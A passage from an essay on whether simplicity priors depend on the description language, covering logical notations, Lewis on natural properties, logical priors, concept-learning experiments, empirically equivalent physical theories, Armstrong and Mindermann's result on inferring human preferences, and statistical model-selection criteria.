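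Now suppose exclusive-or is a primitive, written ⊕, where p ⊕ q means that exactly one of p and q is true. A chain of exclusive-ors is true when an odd number of its members are, so the theory becomes

$$x_1 \oplus x_2 \oplus \cdots \oplus x_{10}$$

which has ten variables and nine operators. With twenty statements, the first notation takes 524,288 clauses of twenty literals, while the second takes 39 symbols.

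The formula is long partly because disjunctive normal form forbids nesting. If we can combine "and", "or" and "not" freely, we can write p ⊕ q as (p ∧ ¬q) ∨ (¬p ∧ q), in which each side appears twice. Repeatedly splitting the ten statements in half and applying this rule gives a formula of 112 literals.

Each of two restricted notations can require exponentially longer descriptions than the other, depending on the theory. Suppose ten rooms have two lamps each. One theory is that every room has at least one lamp on, and another is that some room has both lamps on. Written as an "and" of "or"s, the first theory takes 20 literals and the second takes 1,024 clauses of ten literals each. Writing them as an "or" of "and"s reverses these lengths. Even at one bit per literal, changing the notation shifts the prior odds between the theories by 20,440 bits, and each extra room more than doubles the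 shift.

The invariance theorem doesn't rule this out, because neither notation can contain an interpreter for the other.

### What a definition costs

If a notation with "and", "or" and "not" also allows definitions, we can introduce exclusive-or ourselves:

$$p \oplus q \;:=\; (p \land \lnot q) \lor (\lnot p \land q)$$

This takes 13 symbols, not counting brackets. The theory about ten statements then takes 13 + 19 = 32 symbols, and the one about twenty takes 13 + 39 = 52. Lacking the primitive adds 13 symbols in both cases. That is far fewer than 5,120 literals, but at four bits a symbol it is 52 bits, more than three times the shift between theories A and B in the earlier example.

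A set of definitions works like a short interpreter, so the limit on shifts between universal machines has a counterpart for logical notations. If each of two languages can define the other's primitives in at most d symbols, translation changes the difference in length between two theories by at most 2d. Nomura (2026), in *Creative Integration*, applies this reasoning to scientific theories and claims that if two theories differ by more than 2d, the same one is always shorter in both languages. A language can still gain a primitive that shortens one theory and leaves its rivals almost unchanged, although Nomura argues that nobody can cheat by building a theory into a primitive because the rival description would get longer too.

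### "Everything is F"

David Lewis's *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983) describes the extreme case. Let T be any theory, however complicated, and let F be a predicate that is true of everything in every possible world where T holds and of nothing in any other world. If F is a primitive, T shrinks to the single axiom ∀x F(x), "everything is F". Rival theories can still use the ordinary predicates, so they stay as short as before. The rigged machine V shortened the description of one chosen string in the same way.

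Lewis took the laws of nature to be the regularities in the true theory that best balances simplicity and strength, meaning how much it implies. If the notation includes F, the two no longer trade off, because even a theory that implies every truth about the world can be written as one short axiom. Every regularity would then be a law, which Lewis thought was clearly wrong.

We could try to block this trick by counting definitions toward a theory's length, since defining F in ordinary terms requires stating T in full. But this treats the ordinary terms as the primitives, and the dispute over "grue" was about whether we are entitled to do that. Lewis instead required the primitives in a theory's axioms to refer only to perfectly natural properties. Things that share a natural property really resemble each other, and the usual candidates are mass and charge. F is not a natural property, because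 two things that are both F may have nothing in common except that T holds in their world.

One objection to this reply is that we can't check which properties are natural. A theory in unnatural terms can make the same predictions as one in natural terms, so we can't tell them apart by observation. Lewis held that scientists discover laws and natural properties together, so that physicists believe in properties such as quark colours because those properties appear in their best theory. But a theory is best partly because it is simple, and on Lewis's account its simplicity already depends on which properties are natural. Someone who started from different primitives could reason the same way and reach a different list of natural properties.

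A more practical reason to reject F is that we can't use it to record observations, because to find out whether a single object is F, we would have to know whether T holds everywhere. This excludes extreme cases like F, but it doesn't help much in choosing between ordinary vocabularies for physics, such as one that takes force as a primitive and one that defines it.

### Drawing theories at random

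One could also put a prior directly on the sentences of a logic. If the prior were based on sentence length, "p" and "not not p" would get different probabilities even though they are logically equivalent. At least two constructions avoid this problem.

Demski's *Logical Prior Probability* builds a theory by drawing sentences one at a time from a grammar, which picks each connective, quantifier and symbol with a fixed probability. The process never stops, and it discards any sentence that contradicts those it has kept. The probability of a sentence is the chance that the theory eventually includes it. Suppose p implies q. Once the theory includes p, the process discards any sentence that contradicts q, so it eventually draws q and keeps it. Therefore q is at least as probable as p. Equivalent sentences imply each other, so they have the same probability, whatever their lengths.

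The choice of language still matters because the grammar determines which sentences tend to be drawn first. Suppose each draw has a 1 in 100 chance of settling some question in favour of p and a 1 in 200 chance of settling it in favour of a rival. If we ignore draws that only narrow the options, p wins with probability 2/3. Adding ⊕ to the grammar would make odd-number theories turn up earlier. The numbering of the predicates also matters. In Demski's example, the grammar writes a predicate's number digit by digit, with a chance of 1/11 for each digit and 1/11 for stopping, so predicate 10 is 11 times less likely to be drawn than predicate 1. A sentence that mentions its only predicate five times is therefore about 161,000 times less likely to be drawn with predicate 10 than with predicate 1. Definitions limit this effect too, since a random theory can include a sentence that makes predicate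 2 equivalent to predicate 10.

No program can decide in every case whether a set of sentences is consistent. Demski's computable approximation searches for contradictions for a limited time, and its estimates approach the right values as it extends that time. But if a sentence's proof is too long to find in the time available, the approximation treats that sentence like any other. Two equivalent sentences can then have different estimates, so in practice wording affects the estimates again.

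Demski also compares this prior with one based on Turing machines, and conjectures that each gives any sequence at least roughly the other's probability raised to some fixed power. Raising a probability to a power multiplies the corresponding length in bits, whereas under the invariance theorem lengths differ by at most an added constant. If lengths doubled, for example, a theory that was 10 bits shorter than another would become 20 bits shorter.

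A later version, in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty*, replaces the grammar with a universal reference machine that prints sentences when fed random bits. *A Problem with the Modified Demski Prior* argues that this version lacks the good properties of Solomonoff induction on empirical problems, though the argument is a proof sketch with an acknowledged gap.

In *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic*, Hutter, Ng and colleagues (2012) instead list all the sentences that have a suitable model, which is a fully specified world in which the sentence is true. They choose one such world for each sentence and give the i-th world a weight of 1/(i(i+1)), which gives 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on. The probability of a sentence is the total weight of the chosen worlds in which it is true. Equivalent sentences are true in the same worlds, so they have the same probability.

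These probabilities depend on the order of the list. The first sentence has a probability of at least 1/2, while the thousandth is guaranteed only about one in a million. Listing sentences by length would favour short ones and make the order depend on the primitives, but the construction works with any order. The probabilities also depend on which world is chosen for each sentence. If the first sentence is "object 1 is green" and the world chosen for it contains only green objects, then "everything is green" also has a probability of at least 1/2.

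In return, every sentence on the list has a positive probability. Carnap's m* gave universal laws a probability of zero in an infinite universe, but with this prior the probability that all ravens are black approaches 1 as someone observes more black ravens. With Demski's prior, it doesn't approach 1.

### Length and human difficulty

Psychologists have tested whether a concept's length in a particular logic predicts how hard it is to learn. In *The logic of human learning*, Chater (2000) describes experiments by Jacob Feldman in which people learned to recognise a "species" of amoeba from features such as the size and shape of the nucleus. Feldman measured a species' complexity by the number of literals in its shortest formula using "and", "or" and "not". "Large and round, or large and not round" reduces to "large", which is one literal, while "large and round, or neither" takes four. Species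 with longer formulas were harder to learn. Chater considers this result important, though limited to Boolean concepts.

The prediction of which rule is harder to learn depends on the primitives. In Feldman's notation, the rule "an odd number of these three features" takes ten literals, while "at least two of these three" takes five. If exclusive or (⊕) is added as a primitive, the odd-number rule takes only three and becomes the shorter rule. In a 1961 experiment, Roger Shepard, Carl Hovland and Herbert Jenkins found the odd-number rule the hardest of six rules, including these two, which fits a language without ⊕.

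Kemp, Goodman and Tenenbaum, in *Learning and using relational theories*, extended the idea to relations between objects. In their language, a theory's length is the number of clauses plus the number of places where a predicate, variable or constant appears, and each extra symbol halves the prior probability. Eighteen adults learned six sets of 15 letter pairs. They then imagined a new letter and listed the pairs they expected it to form, first with no example and then after seeing one. For each set, the table gives the length of the theory that Kemp and colleagues believe is shortest, and the correlation between their model's predictions and the number of people who listed each pair.

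| Set of pairs | Symbols | Fit, no example | Fit, one example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every letter with itself and with one special letter | 8 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Each of five letters with each of three others | 17 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| The same, with one pair added and one removed | 25 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Symmetric | 27 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| Transitive | 30 | 0.62 | 0.93 |
| Transitive, with some pairs reversed | 52 | 0.38 | 0.74 |

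The 17-symbol theory shows how definitions affect length. Nine of its symbols define a new predicate that picks out the three letters, and the other eight state a rule that uses it. Listing the 15 pairs would take 60 symbols. If the learner already had the predicate, the theory would need only the eight symbols for the rule.

Some of the high correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because a simpler model, which assumes that the new letter will behave just like one of the old ones, predicted the last set better and did well on three others. The transitive set is a better test because the simpler model can't explain why most people, once they learned that the new letter came before the first letter of the ordering, expected it to come before the others too. People also found the transitive set easier than the version with reversed pairs, while an older measure of complexity by Nelson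 Goodman did not count transitivity as reducing complexity.

In a second experiment, 15 adults saw the triples 221, 331, 441 and 551 and judged which others belonged to the set. They considered 777 much less likely to belong than 778, which the model did not predict. Kemp and colleagues suggest a language in which different variables must stand for different objects. In their original language, "the first two match" takes five symbols, and "the first two match and the third differs" takes ten. The suggested language reverses these lengths, so the prior odds change from 32 to 1 in favour of the first rule to 32 to 1 in favour of the second. Kemp later proposed that the mental language also generalises over objects more readily than over features.

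*In defense of epicycles* (Endress, 2023) argues that formal complexity is generally unrelated to what people find easy, because difficulty depends on the learner's own primitives. People notice that a figure is symmetric more easily than they notice two copies of a shape side by side, although symmetry takes an extra operation, reflection. Adults can learn a pattern of repetition among vowels but not the same pattern among consonants. Rats learn both equally well, so a gross perceptual difference between vowels and consonants is unlikely to be the reason. The pattern has the same formula in both cases, so the formula's length in a single general-purpose logic can't explain why people learn only one.

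Kemp and colleagues could accept much of this, since they present their language as a tentative hypothesis about the mind and stress that their measure depends on the language. But if a theory seems simple to us because our minds have primitives that express it briefly, our sense of simplicity isn't a neutral test of which language to use.

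## What decides between theories that predict the same data?

If two theories give every possible observation the same probability, only their priors can decide between them. The likelihood ratio is 1 whatever the data D turn out to be, so for two such theories, X and Y,

$$\frac{P(X|D)}{P(Y|D)} = \frac{P(X)}{P(Y)}$$

Suppose theory X takes 200 bits in one language and theory Y takes 205. The prior odds are then 32 to 1 in favour of X, and because both theories predict the same data, no observation can change those odds. In another language X takes 206 bits and Y takes 203, so the odds are always 8 to 1 in favour of Y. Once all other theories have been ruled out, people who use the first language are 97% sure of X, while people who use the second are 89% sure of Y. According to *Progress and Gravity* (2019), evidence should eventually bring open-minded people to agree, but only if there are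 no empirically equivalent theories.

If a theory's length is the length of the shortest program that computes its probabilities for observations, then X and Y have the same length, because the same program computes both sets of probabilities. Their lengths can differ only if a theory's description must also specify something unobservable, such as what exists.

### Three kinds of agreement

Some pairs of theories differ only in notation. If a physicist calls electrons positive and protons negative, and changes every formula to match, nobody would say she has a new theory. The philosopher W. V. Quine proposed counting two formulations as one theory if they are empirically equivalent and we can make them logically equivalent by switching predicates. *The Empirical Under-determination Argument Against Scientific Realism for Dual Theories* (2021) objects that some pairs pass this test despite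 good reasons to consider them different theories, so it also requires the two formulations to have the same interpretation.

Other pairs of theories agree on every observation but differ about what exists, or about what would have happened in other circumstances. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* gives the example of "Angel General Relativity", in which tiny invisible angels push every particle exactly as Einstein's equations require. Any experiment that counts against this theory also counts against Einstein's. But the two theories disagree about whether there are angels, and presumably about how the planets would move if there were none.

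Finally, two theories may agree only on the data seen so far. *Religious and Scientific Faith in Simplicity* (2008) compares the natural numbers with the Niven numbers, which are divisible by the sum of their digits, and with the numbers that have no prime divisor above 7. All three sequences begin with 1 to 10. The next term is 11 for the natural numbers and 12 for the other two. The term after 12 is 18 for the Niven numbers and 14 for the third sequence. A simplicity prior matters here too, but only until we see a term on which the theories differ.

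It can be hard to tell whether theories agree on all data or only on the data so far. *On the role of simplicity in science* (2014) counts theories as empirically equivalent if their results are equal "within errors". By that standard, two theories can stop being equivalent when a better instrument reduces the errors.

### Predictions and hidden causes

Solomonoff induction adds up the weights of all the programs that make the same prediction, so it doesn't need to choose between X and Y. How the weight is divided between them doesn't affect its predictions. Together, X and Y have a weight of $2^{-200} + 2^{-205}$ in one language and $2^{-206} + 2^{-203}$ in the other. The change of language lowers the pair's weight by a little under 3 bits relative to theories that predict something else, and data can make up for that.

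The choice of description language does affect answers about hidden causes. If X is general relativity and Y is the angel version, the probability that angels exist is 3% in one language and 89% in the other.

The answer also depends on how finely we divide the theories. Suppose the language that favours X has 100 versions of Y, one for each number of angels per particle from 1 to 100, and each takes 205 bits, five more than X. Each version is 32 times less probable than X, but their combined weight is about three times that of X, so angels become more probable than not. One argument for a low prior, from the essay on angels, is that there is a whole class of theories in which angels push particles, and the angels in this one behave in a very particular way. In most languages, a description of that behaviour would have to include Einstein's equations as well as the angels. But a rigged language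 could give the angels a short description, and no observation would correct the resulting prior, because both theories predict the same data.

### Einstein and Lorentz

Physicists have faced this problem with special relativity. Hendrik Lorentz believed in the ether, a medium that carries light and defines what is truly at rest. In his theory, objects contract as they move through the ether, and this and other effects prevent any instrument from detecting the motion. Albert Einstein's theory of 1905 has no state of true rest. *Similarities between the speed limit in relativity and the sound barrier* (2026) says that the two theories make identical predictions for every conceivable experiment, and that the arguments for Einstein's version rest on conceptual economy, parsimony and explanatory power. The identical predictions require minimal alterations to Lorentz's theory, which *Poincare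 and Special Relativity* (2011) notes was not exactly equivalent to Einstein's as it stood before 1905.

Einstein's supporters argue for his theory over Lorentz's by counting hypotheses. *The origin of the spacetime metric* explains that Einstein derived length contraction from general principles about space and time, whereas Lorentz had to assume, among other things, that the electron deforms as it moves through the ether. Einstein was pleased that he could account for an 1851 experiment on light in a moving liquid without any hypothesis about what the liquid is made of.

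Lorentz's supporters judge a theory by how many concepts a physicist must give up to accept it. *Field-free electrodynamics* (2018) argues that his interpretation keeps Newton's absolute space and time. In a language with "at rest" and "simultaneous" as primitives, Lorentz's theory might well be shorter, since Einstein's has to define both relative to an observer. The paper also reports Lorentz's view that the relativity principle is a hypothesis that could always be refuted. If someone expects the principle to fail one day, their theory agrees with Einstein's on the data so far but not on all future data.

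It is unclear even how much the ether adds to the length of a theory's description. One short axiom can state that some state of motion is true rest. Specifying which one, by giving the Earth's velocity through the ether to ten bits in each of three directions, takes 30 more bits, which no measurement could check.

Jimenez, Peña Garay and colleagues (2026), in *The Coherence Principle*, quantify the preference for special relativity over the ether theory without measuring description length. They list the rules that a well-tested background theory has validated, such as conservation laws and symmetries, and multiply a model's prior by $e^{-\alpha}$ for each rule it breaks without independent motivation. With the default α of 1, one violation by the ether theory gives odds of about 2.7 to 1 for special relativity. Because both theories predict the same data, this penalty of about 1.4 bits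 alone determines which one is favored. They suggest calibrating α by how often the rule-breaking model has won in past disputes. Their estimates of 20% to 40% correspond to odds between 4 to 1 and 1.5 to 1.

That calibration relies on resolved disputes, and no such record exists for disputes that no experiment can resolve. The choice of rules also affects the result, as the choice of description language does. A physicist in 1905 could have listed absolute time among the validated rules and penalized Einstein's theory for violating it. Jimenez and colleagues acknowledge that analysts may disagree about the list and that it changes as physics does.

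### Many worlds and Bohmian particles

In quantum mechanics, a wave function describes a system and changes over time according to the Schrödinger equation. After a measurement with two possible outcomes, the equation alone gives a wave function with a branch for each outcome, but we see only one. Textbooks add postulates for measurement, whereas in Hugh Everett's many-worlds interpretation every branch is real. David Bohm's theory, which develops an idea of Louis de Broglie's, adds particles that always have definite positions and an equation by which the wave function guides them. We see the outcome whose branch contains the particles. Everett's and Bohm's theories, in their standard forms, predict the same results.

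Everett's theory seems simpler than Bohm's if we count laws. *Solving the measurement problem* points out that Bohm's theory needs particles as well as the wave function, while Everett's needs only the wave function. *Why isn't every physicist a Bohmian?* replies that Bohm's theory adds an equation of motion but removes the postulates about measurement. This is a fair answer to textbook quantum mechanics, but not to Everett's theory, which removes those postulates without adding the equation. However, Everett's supporters still have to explain why some branches are more probable than others, and McQueen and Müller say that how to do this is still debated.

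A single world looks much simpler than a vast number of them if we count things instead of laws. *An introduction to many worlds in quantum computation* (2008) distinguishes ontological simplicity, which means less stuff and fewer types of it, from structural simplicity, which means a less complex theory. Description length is much closer to structural simplicity, because a short program can generate an enormous universe. *Classical Many-Worlds Interpretation* (2024) also argues against counting things, because doing so would favour a universe no bigger than the solar system, with vibrations at its edge that imitate the light of distant stars. It is doubtful that Bohm's theory contains less than many-worlds does. *Solving the measurement problem* quotes the charge that such theories are "parallel-universe theories in a state of chronic denial", because the wave function keeps all its branches.

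A theory's length must also include the bits needed to locate the observer. A program counts in Solomonoff induction only if its output begins with what the observer saw, so a program that lists the contents of every branch doesn't qualify. For 1,000 measurements, each with two equally probable outcomes, an Everettian needs 1,000 bits to specify the observer's branch, and a Bohmian needs about as many to specify the particles' starting positions precisely enough to determine the same outcomes. Counting the bits for the positions but not for the branch makes Everett's theory look 1,000 bits shorter than it is.

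McQueen and Müller handle location with a "pointer", a computable rule that picks out the observer's data from the rest of the world. The world and the pointer together give a probability distribution over what the observer experiences, and they measure the complexity of this distribution. Everett and Bohm tie by this measure, as X and Y do when description length covers only predictions.

*Ockham's razor and the interpretations of quantum mechanics* (Krizek, 2017) surveys how physicists and philosophers have used the razor to support opposing interpretations. This is not surprising when one side measures simplicity by the number of laws and another by the number of worlds.

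Collapse theories such as GRW (named after Ghirardi, Rimini and Weber) change the Schrödinger equation so that all branches but one disappear spontaneously. They predict that interference should fade in large enough objects, so experiments can test them against Everett and Bohm.

### Inferring what somebody wants

In the physics examples, choosing the wrong theory has no practical consequences. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that the same problem is more serious when an AI has to infer people's preferences from their behaviour. The paper describes a person by a reward function R, which scores each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns a reward function into behaviour and contains all the person's rationality and biases. The person's behaviour is a policy π, which gives their action in every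 situation. A pair (p, R) is compatible with the person if p(R) = π.

To give the AI the best possible chance, Armstrong and Mindermann assume that it already knows π completely. Further observation then can't help, and all compatible pairs have the same likelihood. There are far too many of them, because for any reward function at all, some planner produces π from it. Three pairs are especially simple to construct:

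| Planner | Reward function |
|---|---|
| Follows π whatever the reward | Zero for everything |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for doing what π does, 0 otherwise |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for doing what π does, 0 otherwise |

None of these pairs contains any information about what the person wants beyond what she does. Armstrong and Mindermann call them degenerate and prove that a simplicity prior can't rank them far below the simplest compatible pair. Suppose the shortest compatible pair takes K bits. A program can run that pair to obtain π, then build any of the degenerate pairs from π with a few more instructions. Armstrong and Mindermann call a language "c-reasonable" if each of these conversions adds at most c bits, so that each degenerate pair takes at most K + c bits. They leave it to intuition how small c should be.

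The same constant also covers the conversion from (p, R) to (−p, −R), where −p is the planner that treats every reward function as its negative. The two minus signs cancel, so the behaviour stays the same even though the reward function is reversed. In the paper's appendix, Alice calls a bet at poker. She may want to win money and judge her chances from the cards, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and judge from his confident manner that he has the better hand. Her call fits both explanations, even though the two rewards are negatives of each other in this situation.

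The strength of the theorem depends on the size of c. If c is 10 bits, the prior can still favour the intended pair over each degenerate one by up to 1,024 to 1, which would be ample. The same limit applies to the intended reward and its opposite, but there a few bits determine which one the prior favours, and those bits may depend on whether the language has "maximise" or "minimise" as its primitive. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that their conclusion is false in some languages, such as one that encodes the intended pair as the single digit 0.

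To conclude that the prior prefers degenerate pairs, they also need the intended pair to be much longer than the shortest one, which they conjecture and argue for informally. The intended pair has to specify every human bias in detail, such as how much an irrelevant number changes what somebody will pay for chocolate, and why it has less effect on what they will pay for wine. Judgements of what is rational also vary between cultures, between people, and even with the order of questions. Nobody has found a simple method for deriving preferences from behaviour, despite a very long search.

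Critics reply that these arguments show that the intended pair is complex, but not that it is more complex than the policy. If human behaviour comes from desires and flawed planning, the intended pair might be the shortest way to generate π, and the degenerate pairs would then be slightly longer. They also say that the argument would undermine physics. We could describe the universe by its laws and initial conditions, or by empty initial conditions and a "law" that the whole of history simply happens, yet few people take this as a reason to distrust simplicity in physics. Defenders of the conjecture can answer that the intended pair determines how biased the person is in every situation. Unless a short program can compute these biases from π, the pair must contain more information than π. Whether such a program exists is an open question, so the conjecture remains unproved.

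Armstrong and Mindermann extend their result to two measures of complexity that also count running time, so switching to those measures doesn't help. Asking people what they want is of limited help, because their answers are also behaviour, and interpreting them requires an assumption about when people are sincere. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an AI needs "normative assumptions" about what people want or how they reason, that observation can't supply these assumptions, and that humans must already share some of them to understand one another.

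### One theory, a better theory or a convention

Some philosophers deny that equivalent theories are rivals. *Lorentz's theory and special relativity are completely identical* defends this position even for the theories' claims about space and time. *Does special relativity theory tell us anything new about space and time?* argues that Lorentz and Einstein make claims about different features of reality, and that the two theories agree about both sets of features. If so, they disagree only about which quantities to call "space" and "time". On this view, the permanent odds of 32 to 1 are between two wordings, and we should add their weights. This seems right for notational variants, but it is harder to accept for theories that disagree about whether angels exist.

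Others treat simplicity as evidence of truth. *Progress and Gravity* finds it plausible that, other things being equal, simpler theories deserve higher priors, and notes that scientists largely agree about which theories are simple. In its main example, from the 1910s, Gunnar Nordström's theory of gravity was simpler than Einstein's general relativity, so it was more reasonable to favour Nordström's theory until the evidence came in for Einstein's. But observations could decide between them only because their predictions differed. We can check how often the simpler theory wins in such cases, but not how often the simpler of two observationally equivalent theories is true. Treating simplicity as evidence also still requires a language in which to measure it.

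The third position is that the choice is a convention. Henri Poincaré thought physicists adopted relativity because it was convenient, and that no physical fact required them to. Krizek similarly treats Ockham's razor as a rule for describing experience with as few symbols as needed, which may not tell us anything about the things themselves.

Conventionalism is easy to accept in physics, where either theory gives the same predictions, but it doesn't work for preferences. A planner and reward function (p, R) and their negatives (−p, −R) look like notational variants, because minimising the negative of a reward is the same as maximising the reward. But if an AI takes the reward function out of the pair and maximises it with its own planner, it will do what the person wants if the function is R and the opposite if it is −R.

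## Is there a measure of simplicity that does not depend on language?

Several measures of simplicity stay the same when someone rewrites the hypotheses in different symbols. But each measure requires an input, such as a family of curves, a prior over parameters or a list of possible observations, and people who use different languages may choose different inputs.

### Straight lines in different variables

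Suppose a van travels 12 kilometres per litre of fuel with a load of one tonne, and 8 with a load of two. The straight line through these points predicts 4 kilometres per litre with three tonnes. If we record the same journeys in litres per kilometre, the values are 1/12 and 1/8, and the straight line through them predicts 1/6 with three tonnes, or 6 kilometres per litre. Either line becomes a curve when we plot it in the other variable. The two records contain the same information, but the simplest fit to each gives a different prediction.

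The philosopher Graham Priest argued in "Gruesome Simplicity" (1976) that interdefinable variables can produce conflicting predictions in this way. With a free choice of variables, we can get any prediction we like. Let x be the load and y the kilometres per litre, and define

$$w = y - 3(x-1)(x-2)$$

With one tonne or two, w equals y, so the data look the same. A straight line in w gives w = 4 with three tonnes, so y = 10. Changing the 3 in the definition of w changes this prediction. The definition looks contrived because it mentions the two loads already measured, but a definition of y in terms of w mentions them too, as with "green" and "grue". Other alternative variables, such as litres per kilometre, don't look contrived.

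### Counting parameters

Statisticians often measure the simplicity of a family of curves instead of a single curve. Hirotugu Akaike's criterion, AIC, gives a family the score

$$\mathrm{AIC} = -2\ln \hat{L} + 2k$$

where $\hat{L}$ is the likelihood of the family's best-fitting curve, k is the number of adjustable parameters, and lower scores are better. An extra parameter is worth having only if it makes the data more than e (about 2.7) times as probable. Fatollahi and Alishahi (2022), in *Simplicity and the Sub-Family Problem for Model Selection*, explain that the score estimates how well the curve that best fits one set of data will predict more data from the same source. Flexible families fit more of the noise, and the penalty corrects for that. Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober argued in 1994 that this explains why simpler theories tend to predict better.

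Scott DeVito objected in 1997 that the number of parameters changes when we describe the hypotheses differently, as in the grue problem. Forster replied in 1999 that "number of adjustable parameters" is a loose name for a quantity in Akaike's theorem that doesn't depend on language. Forster is right about rewriting a single family. The family of straight lines has two dimensions and the same best-fitting line whether we specify each line by its slope and intercept or by its heights at two points, and even if we write the slope as the sum of two numbers.

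This doesn't help with the van, because straight lines in kilometres per litre and straight lines in litres per kilometre are different families rather than two descriptions of one family. Both families have two dimensions and fit the two journeys perfectly, so their scores tie under the same assumptions about measurement error. More journeys could break the tie, but only if one family fit them better than the other.

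Forster and Sober noticed a further difficulty, the sub-family problem. Suppose the best parabola has a $-2\ln\hat{L}$ of 100 and the best cubic has 99. The family of parabolas has three parameters and scores 106, while the family of cubics has four and scores 107, so AIC selects the parabolas. But we can also define a family whose only member is that best cubic. It has no adjustable parameters, so it scores 99 and beats both.

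Forster and Sober answer that we know this score to be misleading. They compare it to a kitchen scale whose reading we raise by 10 kg if a coin lands heads and lower by 10 kg if it lands tails. The reading is right on average, but anyone who saw the coin land heads knows that 17 kg is too high. Fatollahi and Alishahi think this answer would also discredit a specific cubic that someone had a theoretical reason to consider before seeing the data. They require every candidate family to have some motivation independent of the data. This requirement excludes the cubic made to fit the data but allows both ways of recording fuel use.

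### Averaging over parameters

Bayesians can penalise flexible models without counting anything. The marginal likelihood of a model M is the probability it gives the data on average, over all values of its parameters θ:

$$P(D|M) = \int P(D|\theta, M)\,P(\theta|M)\,d\theta$$

A fair-coin model gives any exact sequence of ten tosses a probability of 1/1,024. A more flexible model, in which the chance of heads, p, could be anything from 0 to 1 with all values equally probable, gives a sequence with five heads a probability of 1/2,772. Such a sequence therefore favours the fair coin by 2.7 to 1, even though the flexible model includes the fair coin as a special case, because the flexible model gives more of its probability to other sequences. If the sequence has one head instead, the flexible model gives it a probability of 1/110 and is favoured by 9.3 to 1.

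The marginal likelihood doesn't depend on the length of the formulas, but it does depend on the prior over p. Suppose we treat all values of p², the chance of two heads in a row, as equally probable, instead of all values of p. After one head in ten tosses, the data then favor the flexible model by only 3.1 to 1, rather than 9.3 to 1. If we keep the original prior and express it in terms of p², it is no longer even, and the ratio is still 9.3 to 1. So the marginal likelihood depends on which parameter we give an even prior, but not on which parameter we use to express a given prior. The range of the prior matters too. If the data restrict a line's slope to a small part of the range from −10 to 10, widening an even prior from that range to −1,000 to 1,000 makes the marginal likelihood about 100 times smaller, a loss of 6.6 bits.

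The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) seems to avoid this problem, but only because it leaves out the terms that contain the prior over parameters. It replaces AIC's 2k with k ln n, where n is the number of observations. Fatollahi and Alishahi describe it as an estimate of the marginal likelihood. With 1,000 observations, each parameter adds a penalty of about 5 bits, the same as in Grünwald's coarser code for Markov chains. Widening the range of slopes would change the prior, moving the actual posterior odds by 6.6 bits but leaving BIC unchanged.

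Comparing the probabilities of lines and parabolas also raises a logical problem. Every straight line is a parabola whose squared term is zero, so the claim that some parabola is correct can't be less probable than the claim that some line is. Fatollahi and Alishahi avoid this by removing the lines from the family of parabolas. Forster and Sober had already considered that solution and rejected it because, in their view, it replaces the original question with a different one.

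### Message length and normalised maximum likelihood

Forster has often objected that Bayesian estimates vary with language, and some do. After nine heads in ten tosses, with a uniform prior over p, the posterior density is highest at p = 0.9. If we rewrite the same prior in terms of p², the peak moves to p = 8/9.

Dowe, Gardner and Oppy (2006), in *Bayes not Bust!*, reply that Chris Wallace's principle of minimum message length avoids this. Like MDL, it selects the hypothesis that gives the shortest two-part message, but it derives the length of the first part from an explicit prior. In the strict version, before seeing any data, the statistician sorts all possible data sets into groups and gives each group one estimate, to minimize the expected message length. For 100 coin tosses and a uniform prior over the probability of heads, there are ten groups, and any result from 33 to 49 heads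 gives the estimate 0.41. The grouping depends only on the probabilities of the data sets, which don't change when we relabel the parameter, provided we transform the prior to match.

Someone still has to choose the prior, and Dowe and colleagues acknowledge that the sender and receiver must agree on a language they both consider reasonably efficient. They do show how to make a prior that doesn't depend on the units of measurement. For the spread of a set of measurements, they give the range from 1 to 10 the same weight as the range from 10 to 100, so it doesn't matter whether someone measures in nanometres or light-years. This works because we already believe that the units are irrelevant, but we have no similar belief to help us decide whether fuel use is linear in kilometres per litre.

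Normalised maximum likelihood, which Yuri Shtarkov introduced in 1987 and which later became a standard tool of MDL, does without a prior over parameters. It takes the probability of the data under the best-fitting parameters $\hat\theta$ and divides it by the sum of the same quantity over all data sets that could have occurred:

$$\frac{P(D|\hat\theta(D))}{\sum_{D'} P(D'|\hat\theta(D'))}$$

The denominator is large if the model could have fitted almost any data well. For ten tosses of a coin with unknown bias it is 4.66, so flexibility adds $\log_2 4.66$, or 2.2 bits, to the code length. For the fair-coin model it is 1, which adds nothing. If nine of the ten tosses are heads, the flexible model is favored by 8.5 to 1, close to the 9.3 to 1 that the marginal likelihood gives with a uniform prior over the probability of heads.

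Relabelling the parameters does not change these numbers, because the best fit is the same under any labels. But for many ordinary models, including straight lines with normally distributed errors, the denominator is infinite until someone limits the range of the data or the parameters. Someone also has to choose the family of models first, for example whether to fit straight lines to kilometres per litre or to litres per kilometre.

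### The capacity of a class

The VC dimension, a concept from statistical learning theory, measures the flexibility of a class of yes-or-no rules without using parameters. Named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, it is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. Straight lines that divide a plane have a VC dimension of three. They can produce all eight labellings of three points that aren't in a row, but for any four points there is at least one labelling they can't produce. For example, no line separates one diagonal pair of a square's corners from the other.

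*Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, 2026) argues that VC dimension is a more robust measure of capacity than the number of parameters. The curves sin(αx) have one parameter but infinite VC dimension, because a suitable α can produce any labelling of certain arbitrarily large sets of points. Renaming the points one-to-one can make every boundary look different without changing which labellings the class allows. Treating each pair of observations as one can lower the VC dimension, but it also halves the number of observations, so the guarantees stay the same. These guarantees are the main reason to care about capacity. Training errors reliably indicate errors on new data for all the rules in a class, whatever the source of the data, exactly when the class has finite VC dimension.

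Capacity belongs to classes, however, and a class that contains only a few extremely wiggly curves has a low one. To get a preference among the rules in a large class, the statistician divides it into a sequence of smaller classes $H_1, H_2, \dots$ with weights w(n), and adds to each rule's training error a penalty proportional to

$$\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{VCdim}(H_n) - \ln w(n) - \ln \delta}{m}}$$

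where m is the number of examples and δ is the accepted risk that the guarantee fails. The theory accepts any division made before the data arrive. We can even put every rule in a class of its own, in which case only the weights differ. One textbook suggests basing those weights on description length, which brings us back to the choice of language.

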